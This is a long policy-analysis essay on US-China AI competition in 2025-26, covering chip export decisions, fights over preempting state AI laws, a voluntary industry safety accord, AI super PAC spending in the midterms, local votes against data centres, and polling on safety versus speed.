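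Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a cooler reply from China's foreign ministry, which said it "respects the US side's wording". Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also asked for the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. China had used much the same name for a meeting with Biden's officials in Geneva in May 2024, so Guo's wording made the talks sound like a continuation of an earlier process, whereas the Americans presented them as new.

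The different names are poor evidence that the two sides wanted to discuss different technologies. Trump thinks AI is badly named and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, has followed him, and its *US, China plan AI incident channel* calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an "SI platform". The American and Chinese accounts agree on the substance. Both describe talks on risks and benefits, a meeting in November and an incident channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested that the talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government.

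The incident channel depends on each government learning about accidents at its own AI companies, since it can't warn its rival about one that a company has kept to itself. The announcement didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

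Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

By 11 November Bessent was telling the National Committee on US–China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were setting up the incident channel, and he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. In Sputnik's account, he announced no results from a completed round of talks and no agreed threshold for a warning.

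### Would relative power predict the same?

Ezgi Şahin's *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (2026) applies neoclassical realism to American and Chinese military AI. Şahin argues that competition pushes both countries toward the same goals, such as combining data from many sources, linking sensors to weapons and making decisions faster, but that domestic institutions determine how each country pursues them. The United States relies on a loose network of companies, universities and government agencies, while China relies on central planning and close ties between civilian and military work. The standards and equipment that other countries adopt may draw them toward one model or the other.

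A purely systemic theory would also predict the shared goals, since Waltz expected rivals to copy each other's successful practices. Domestic politics is needed to explain the different methods, but Şahin's cause is very close to the outcome, since a country with a powerful private sector would be expected to develop military AI through private companies. The argument would be more informative if it also predicted something less obvious, such as which armed forces will adopt AI sooner or which kinds of project will fail. The contrast between the two countries' methods has also blurred. The American government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, while some of China's best AI models come from private laboratories.

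Relative power explains much of the wider rivalry. We would expect a country that leads in chips to restrict their sale, and a country that lacks them to develop its own and use its existing chips carefully. Both would want warning of any accident that might look like an attack. A purely systemic account has more trouble explaining the American reversal on chip sales, because the United States led in computing power and saw China as its main rival before and after the change.

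The systemic explanation is that China found a new source of leverage. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Sullivan thinks the United States could have managed this, and that Trump's officials made the weakness look worse by talking about it. Trump's administration blocked sales of the H20 that same month and allowed them again in July, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. This is good evidence that Chinese pressure influenced the decision. Pressure explains the H200 decision less well, because that came in December, after China had agreed to suspend its newest restrictions for a year. By then Trump's officials probably had more freedom to choose, and their belief that America wins by selling its technology better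 explains their choice.

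## Does American politics push AI developers to go faster?

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and signed an executive order against state AI laws. The chip sales seemed likely to help Chinese developers, while the order was meant to spare American developers from rules that might slow them down. Officials defended both policies as ways to win the race with China. Since that argument can support such different policies, we can't use it to judge which will work, but it is useful to anyone who already wants one of them.

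American politics could speed up AI by giving developers new reasons to hurry, such as government contracts, or by removing rules that would hold them back. In Richardson's model, new reasons to hurry raise a country's domestic drive (g), while removing rules lowers its resistance (a). Most of the political fight since 2025 has been about resistance.

### How rivalry becomes an argument against rules

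In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race because a month of extra speed does more for national security than a month of oversight.

Much of his evidence comes from what AI companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also argued that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's submission was more mixed. It warned that developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough energy, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess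 any powerful AI system quickly.

Technology companies used this argument before the current race began. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Politicians of both parties talk about beating China, but they disagree about regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in 2025 that America should "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style regulations. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in 2023 that China could leap ahead and set the rules, but Democrats generally argued that well-designed safeguards would help America lead.

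The submissions show what companies wanted, but they don't show that the companies changed the policy. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, two months before OpenAI and Google sent their submissions.

Abiri also claims that each side's deregulation justifies the other's. In July 2023 China published its final rules for generative AI, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor he cites, thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. American opponents of regulation can point to that advantage, and Chinese officials can point to American deregulation in turn. Neither government then wants an international agreement that might restrain it more than its rival.

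The timing doesn't fit such a cycle very well. China relaxed its draft in 2023, when Biden's administration was preparing to add requirements for AI developers. Chinese officials may have been reacting to the success of ChatGPT, or to a weak economy at home. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's secrecy makes the evidence circumstantial, and that China kept its political controls on content. He has good evidence that Americans use China as an argument against regulation, but much less evidence that either country's deregulation caused the other's.

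### What would falling behind cost?

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold. Extra speed must produce a lasting lead, regulation must slow developers enough to matter, and being first must bring more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He disputes the first assumption with figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

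But a defender of speed could use the same figures. A rule that delayed new models by two months would hardly matter if America were two years ahead, but it would erase a two-month lead. Even a short period behind could be damaging if the leader can find weaknesses in computer networks faster than others can repair them. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and they don't need a permanent lead to do that. Users' votes on chatbot answers are also a poor measure of military usefulness.

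Much therefore depends on how far a rule would slow developers down. Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that these generally had little effect on competitiveness. AI may be different. The danger of falling behind is a strong argument against a long one-sided pause, and perhaps against a slow licensing system, but a weak one against requiring a company to publish its safety plan and report accidents, since that is unlikely to take months.

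### The fight over state laws

Several American states have passed laws of this milder kind. In September 2025 California required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, so it mainly affects companies that use AI rather than those that develop it.

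Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the warning about China had not persuaded enough senators to keep the moratorium.

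Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

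Federal pressure can matter even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court. Before any judge ruled, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with a weaker one that mainly requires notices. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's politicians had already delayed the law and argued about revising it.

Utah is a clearer example of pressure, and the target was a Republican. Doug Fiefia, a state representative, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia challenged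 a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote.

Members of Congress have also sought a compromise. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte for a three-year freeze on state AI laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

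On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed changing this ceiling to a minimum standard. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

The industry's main argument for a single national law is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. As a more concrete example, the group's head, Matt Schruers, said at a debate on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do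 it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

That is a reasonable complaint, but it has little to do with who trains the most capable model first. Trahan's floor would not fully resolve it, because strict states could still differ from one another. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

### An accord without penalties

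While Congress argued about binding rules, Trump obtained a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company is to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
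2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The FTC can sometimes act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise, but proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be hard when each company can choose its own test.

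The accord could still be useful, because an outside auditor may find a problem that the developer missed, and Congress could later make the four commitments law, which the text suggests may make sense. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and none of the commitments sets a point at which a company must stop training a model or delay its release.

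In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may both prefer to slow down but need assurance that the other will do the same. The accord provides little of that assurance, since a company can meet all four commitments while training its next model as fast as it can. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which might eventually include limits on speed.

### What did the election money buy?

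The industry also tried to influence who would write binding rules by funding super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

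The writer Molly White counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats (reported in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). The total is higher in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which gives more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These figures probably include state races and other spending that White left out.

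The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

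Its effect on other politicians is harder to see, because a legislator who drops an AI bill for fear of the same treatment may leave no record of her reason. But the New York race also hurt the industry. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

Both networks then became more cautious. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. On the eve of the vote, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) observed that the networks' advertisements also largely avoided mentioning AI.

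In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It is also unclear how loyal the winners will be to the network. Byron Donalds, for example, won the governorship of Florida after the network spent over $2 million supporting him, but he had publicly favoured state AI regulation.

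The clearest failure was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Republican Senator Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reads the wider results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that the pro-AI groups struggled to win races despite their spending. However, Republicans lost across the country amid high prices and a war in Iran, so AI may have made little difference to many of these results.

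### What can the new Congress do?

The Democrats will control both houses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

With these majorities, Democrats can open investigations but can't pass most laws over Republican opposition. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump has already threatened to use his veto against the Democrats' agenda. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future told reporters that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". So the network may need to keep the support of only 41 senators to block regulation.

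The Democrats' firmest plans are therefore for oversight. They want to question AI companies about how they disclose safety incidents, and to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip sales. They have not decided how to organise this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Trahan's revised bill would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

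Some of the effort is bipartisan. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican. They want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus has not agreed to slow developers down, and its founders may believe they won't have to choose between safety and American leadership.

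### Is the United States too divided to respond?

Schweller's theory of underbalancing is one way to judge how these divisions affect the response to China. He did not write about AI, so the scores below come from applying his four factors to it, not from published findings.

| Factor | Evidence from 2025–26 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Leaders of both parties see China as a rival in AI, but disagree about chip sales and safety rules | High on the threat, low on the response |
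| Elite cohesion | Democrats plan subpoenas and may try impeachment, while Republicans disagree about state laws | Low |
| Social cohesion | Partisan distrust runs deep, but most people still accept the country's basic institutions | Middling, and the least certain score |
| Vulnerability | Trump's party lost both houses, but the political system is not close to falling | Moderate for the government, low for the regime |

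American politicians can agree about China and still be divided over speed and safety. In November the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. That same month, Trahan and Obernolte could not agree on how far a federal law should override the states. The two super PAC networks both promote AI and disagree mainly about the rules.

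Scores like these would lead Schweller to expect a late and inconsistent response, and chip policy fits that expectation. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, a company now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. But an official who thinks America wins by spreading its technology would not call the approvals underbalancing, and the term also requires China to be an unappeasable aggressor.

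The theory does not predict that American developers will slow down. In Schweller's cases, divided governments had trouble raising taxes and soldiers. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so they don't have to wait for Congress to agree. In 1870 the Senate could stop Grant from annexing Santo Domingo by refusing its consent, whereas developers in 2026 can go ahead unless Congress acts, so a minority that blocks legislation helps them keep their pace. But the same obstacles to legislation protect state laws, since Congress has to pass a statute to override them.

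American politics therefore seems to allow developers to race more than it pushes them to. They already have commercial reasons to hurry, and it is unclear how much the rules that Congress has failed to pass would have slowed them.

The chip restrictions test Schweller's theory. If Congress enacts a strict ban and the administration enforces it consistently, the country will have balanced against the threat despite its divisions, and agreement about the threat will have mattered more than his theory suggests. If the ban fails because the parties are fighting over investigations and vetoes, that would support his theory. If it fails mainly because of Nvidia's lobbying, that would be closer to Lobell's account, in which a company that profits from trade with a rival does not share the government's fear of that rival.

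## Can public opinion slow AI development?

Nvidia can lobby the officials who decide on chip exports, but most people who want slower or safer AI can only vote and answer polls. Votes and polls change policy only if leaders notice what the public wants, fear the consequences of ignoring it, and control something that developers need. A mayor can refuse a building permit but can't tell a company how to test its models. A president has more power over developers but answers to voters who care about many other things.

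Texas met all of these conditions in 2026. On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican seeking re-election, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he still lost six weeks later to Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium. The timing suggests that Abbott acted out of fear of the voters, but we can't be sure.

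### When the public will not let leaders compromise

Public pressure can also make a government less willing to compromise with a rival, as in the Cod Wars, four fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain from 1952 to 1976. In each one Iceland claimed a wider band of sea, British trawlers kept fishing there, and Icelandic patrol ships harassed them. Britain shut its ports to Icelandic fish in the first dispute and sent warships in the other three.

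Iceland had few patrol ships, but it hosted an American base at Keflavík that tracked Soviet submarines. Iceland's leaders threatened to expel the Americans and leave NATO. Britain's allies then pressed Britain to settle, and Iceland got most of what it wanted every time.

*Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?* (Steinsson, 2015) tested four theories on the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Both governments endangered NATO over fishing rights, whereas structural realists would expect them to put their security first and protect the alliance. Steinsson found that domestic pressure distorted leaders' pursuit of security in every dispute, as neoclassical realists would expect.

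Good Authority's *When tiny Iceland did beat England* (2016) describes the domestic pressure on the Icelandic and British governments. Icelandic opposition parties, newspapers and voters likened compromise to treason. In Britain, the trawling industry had an ally in the Ministry of Agriculture and Fisheries, which wanted tougher measures than the Foreign Office did. Neither government understood how much pressure the other was under. British officials heard contradictory statements from Icelandic politicians and wrongly concluded that Iceland was divided and not fully committed. The political scientists Vasquez and Owsiak also find that domestic politics in both countries encouraged escalation in the dispute of 1971–73.

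Iceland's position hardened during that dispute. In July 1972 it was reportedly prepared to let British trawlers take 156,000 tons of fish a year. By the following spring it offered only 117,000, while Britain asked for 145,000. They settled on 130,000 in November 1973, so Britain got less than Iceland would apparently have accepted at the start.

Steinsson thinks Iceland won because British leaders had more freedom to give way as the danger to the alliance grew. But Iceland also had more at stake. Fishing supplied about a quarter of its GDP and at least half of its export earnings, so even a government under no public pressure might have fought hard. Domestic politics is most useful for explaining why Icelandic ministers who wanted to stay in NATO threatened to leave it. Those threats worked because of the military base at Keflavík. Steinsson's neoclassical realist prediction was also fairly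 easy to satisfy, and the four disputes are not independent tests because they involved the same two countries.

An inability to compromise helps a government only when the other side is freer to concede. If American and Chinese leaders both faced publics that treated restraint in AI as surrender, neither could concede as Britain did in the Cod Wars. Steinsson's *Do liberal ties pacify?* (2017) concludes that democracy, trade and shared institutions made those disputes more contentious but made actual war impossible. The United States and China trade heavily but have no alliance like NATO to restrain them.

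Public pressure can also limit authoritarian governments, although they have more control over it. Jessica Chen Weiss found in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Chinese leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests, which make it politically risky for them to back down, and suppress others when they want room to negotiate.

### What people say about AI

The Cod Wars are probably not a close parallel, because existing surveys give little sign that Americans and Chinese people care about leading in AI as much as Icelanders cared about fishing.

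Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. The polling company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents in every country agreed on average that AI needs regulation, and support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of regulation people wanted. In this kind of experiment, respondents choose between invented proposals with varying features, and researchers compare the choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen. Each proposal here favoured either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Respondents read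 about the benefits and risks of AI at work, in policing and in war before judging proposals for each use.

| Country | Innovation or safety? | Government or companies? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Leans toward safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
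| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Across all countries, respondents chose proposals that favoured safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals that favoured innovation about 44 percent. This 12-percentage-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gap on either of the other features. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Left-right ideology made no difference to respondents' choices.

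China and the United States are the two leading AI powers and the only two countries whose publics have no preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences also reflect a country's competitive position. That explanation is plausible, but two countries are too few to rule out others, such as a general distrust of international bodies. These attitudes are also much less firm than Icelandic attitudes to the Cod Wars. An American president who signed an AI agreement with Beijing would face a public with no settled view, at least until politicians and companies began to argue about it.

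Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Political leaders probably spend more time with such people than with anyone else, so they may underestimate how much the wider public wants caution.

Respondents in the experiment stated their priorities without having to give anything up for safety. Gallup asked more directly about the trade-off between safety and speed in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology. In that survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The same year, Pew Research Center found that half of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the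 growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

Stanciuc reports that voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety before the AI race in earlier polls. Their answers might change if they believed that a rival was ahead. A poll can't show how a warning about China would affect them, because that requires an experiment in which only some respondents receive the warning.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China might be starting. Some then read an argument for staying ahead of China, while others read about the dangers of an arms race or about humanity's common interests. The argument for staying ahead did little to change opinions, but the warning about an arms race reduced support for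 spending more on military AI.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants restraint, but the experiment is old, and none of its respondents were told that China had overtaken the United States. The introduction may also have made every respondent think about competition, in which case the nationalist argument would have had little further effect. A better test would be to repeat Gallup's question after telling a random half of respondents that China had taken the lead.

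### What did voters do?

Data centres give people who dislike AI or its side effects something local to vote against. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one for a measure that *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) called the first of its kind. It requires the city to ask voters before creating certain tax districts that help pay for development and are worth or cost more than $10 million. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, went further and banned data centres permanently. The ban won 88 percent of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, and only another vote can lift it.

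Many more places voted on 3 November. The trackers all show that voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance, but their totals differ.

| Count | Measures | Results | In Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia and CNBC, in Stanciuc | 41 | 40 against data centres, 1 exception | 21 |
| Data Centers on the Ballot, early on 4 November | 45 | 33 passed, 6 projected to pass, 1 failed, 5 with no results yet | 20 |
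| Rosebud Consulting | 45 | 44 passed, 1 exception | 21 |

The middle row comes from Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and the last from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Engadget's count was incomplete, but its total would also be 44 out of 45 if the six projected measures and the five late ones all passed. Ballotpedia's figure probably still differs because the trackers included different measures, some of which dealt with data centres only indirectly.

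Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, is the exception in every count. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, so even this result was hardly a vote for a particular data centre.

Some of the successful measures banned data centres or paused their construction, while others limited their energy use or required public approval for each project. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

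A success rate of about 98 percent may not hold for American communities in general, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are numerous and well organised. Surveys are a better measure of national opinion, and they also show opposition, though by smaller margins. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. FOX 2 Detroit reports that six in ten adults told Pew they would not be comfortable with one nearby. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed construction in their communities.

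The NBC poll also found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters can have several major factors, so this figure doesn't show how AI ranked against prices, health care or the war in Iran. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio poll, warned against attributing candidates' defeats directly to data centres. He thought the issue was part of a larger concern about the cost of living, household utility bills and local taxes. This is one researcher's view of one state, but it fits the complaints he heard there, which were mostly about electricity.

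### How much construction can voters stop?

A city council can keep a data centre out of its own city, but the developer can often find another site. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) observed in April that city restrictions matter much less than state bans, and that at least 11 states were considering bills to pause new construction. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) listed a proposed Ohio initiative for a statewide ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The ban would cover almost any site large enough to train a leading model.

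Two Texas data centres already under construction, Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, have a combined planned capacity of 8,220 megawatts, nearly six times the 1,400-megawatt maximum for Meta's planned data centre in Piqua. Hinojosa wants her moratorium to last until Texas has new laws on property rights, air, and the use of water and electricity. Legislators could pass these in a session that runs until the middle of 2027. Pausing new permits until then would delay future sites, but the moratorium would affect AI much sooner if it also stopped work on sites already under construction.

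Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. That share is closer to an upper limit on the lost capacity than to a forecast of it. Suppose developers plan 100 units of capacity, 45 of them in these states. If new rules block 20 of the 45 and developers build 15 of those elsewhere, the country loses 5. Developers also abandon some announced projects for other reasons, so they might never have built some of the blocked capacity anyway.

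There is evidence that local opposition was delaying projects before the election. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted about $98 billion of American data center projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. But some of these projects will open only a few months late, and others will move. To measure the effect on AI development, we would need to compare developers' working capacity a year or two later with what they would have had without the opposition.

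Investors seem to have expected some effect. FOX 2 Detroit describes a post-election sell-off of AI stocks that wiped out trillions of dollars in value, and connects it with fears that construction would slow. If investors become less willing to fund data centres, the votes could slow developers even in places that welcome them. However, share prices can recover quickly, and investors may have had other worries, such as the new Congress.

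### Higher bills and the race incentive

Opposition to data centres makes it harder to build quickly, but it does not remove the incentive to race. In Richardson's terms, angry voters increase resistance at home, while Chinese developers who want AI for their own reasons would carry on.

This resistance may also be easy to buy off. Durkin found that worries about rising electricity bills and a vulnerable grid were about equally common in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. On 5 November, two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and offered new plans for protecting the environment. If it keeps this promise and local opposition fades, construction could return to its earlier pace at a somewhat higher cost. People who fear AI itself would have no reason to change their minds, but the ballot measures did not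 record voters' reasons for opposing the data centres.

Timing is also a problem, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build. If Texas refuses a permit in 2026, that mostly reduces the computing power available in 2027 or later. In Gan's illustrative scenario, rules that slowed the leader late in the race made a catastrophe more likely. Gan did not study data centres, but the result is a reason not to assume that every delay improves safety.

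A shortage of sites could also make American companies compete harder with one another. Local restrictions affect developers based on where they build, regardless of how cautious they are. The Nexus Hubbard site in Texas, for example, is meant mostly for Anthropic, which has paid for election campaigns in favour of stronger AI safeguards. If Texas stopped work there, Anthropic could lose computing power while a less cautious rival with sites in other states carried on.

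## Can a company's governance resist the pressure to race?

A developer that loses computing power while a less cautious rival keeps building must either accept a weaker position or cut corners to keep up, a choice that realists would recognise. If we treat frontier developers like states, market competition takes the place of systemic pressure, and each company's internal arrangements take the place of domestic politics. The chief executive and the board resemble the foreign policy executive, while investors and staff resemble the domestic groups whose support leaders need. A company's ability to raise money, buy chips and hire researchers is its version of state capacity.

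Neoclassical realists built their theory for states, so applying it to companies is useful only if it helps explain what companies do. The competitive pressure seems real to people who study AI risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, at 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities. They gave it a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic results, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations took no new precautions. With practical precautions, the figure fell to 10 percent or less. These are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but they imply that precautions can reduce the danger of racing.

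### Where firms differ from states

Companies have a government above them, so they do not operate in anarchy. Congress could in principle make every American developer slow down at once, whereas nobody can order the United States and China to do so. But Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies than to constrain them, because those companies add to national power.

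A government can also punish a company for setting limits. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The dispute was about military use of AI rather than how fast Anthropic developed it, but it shows that a company can appeal to a court against a much stronger opponent, which a small state usually can't do.

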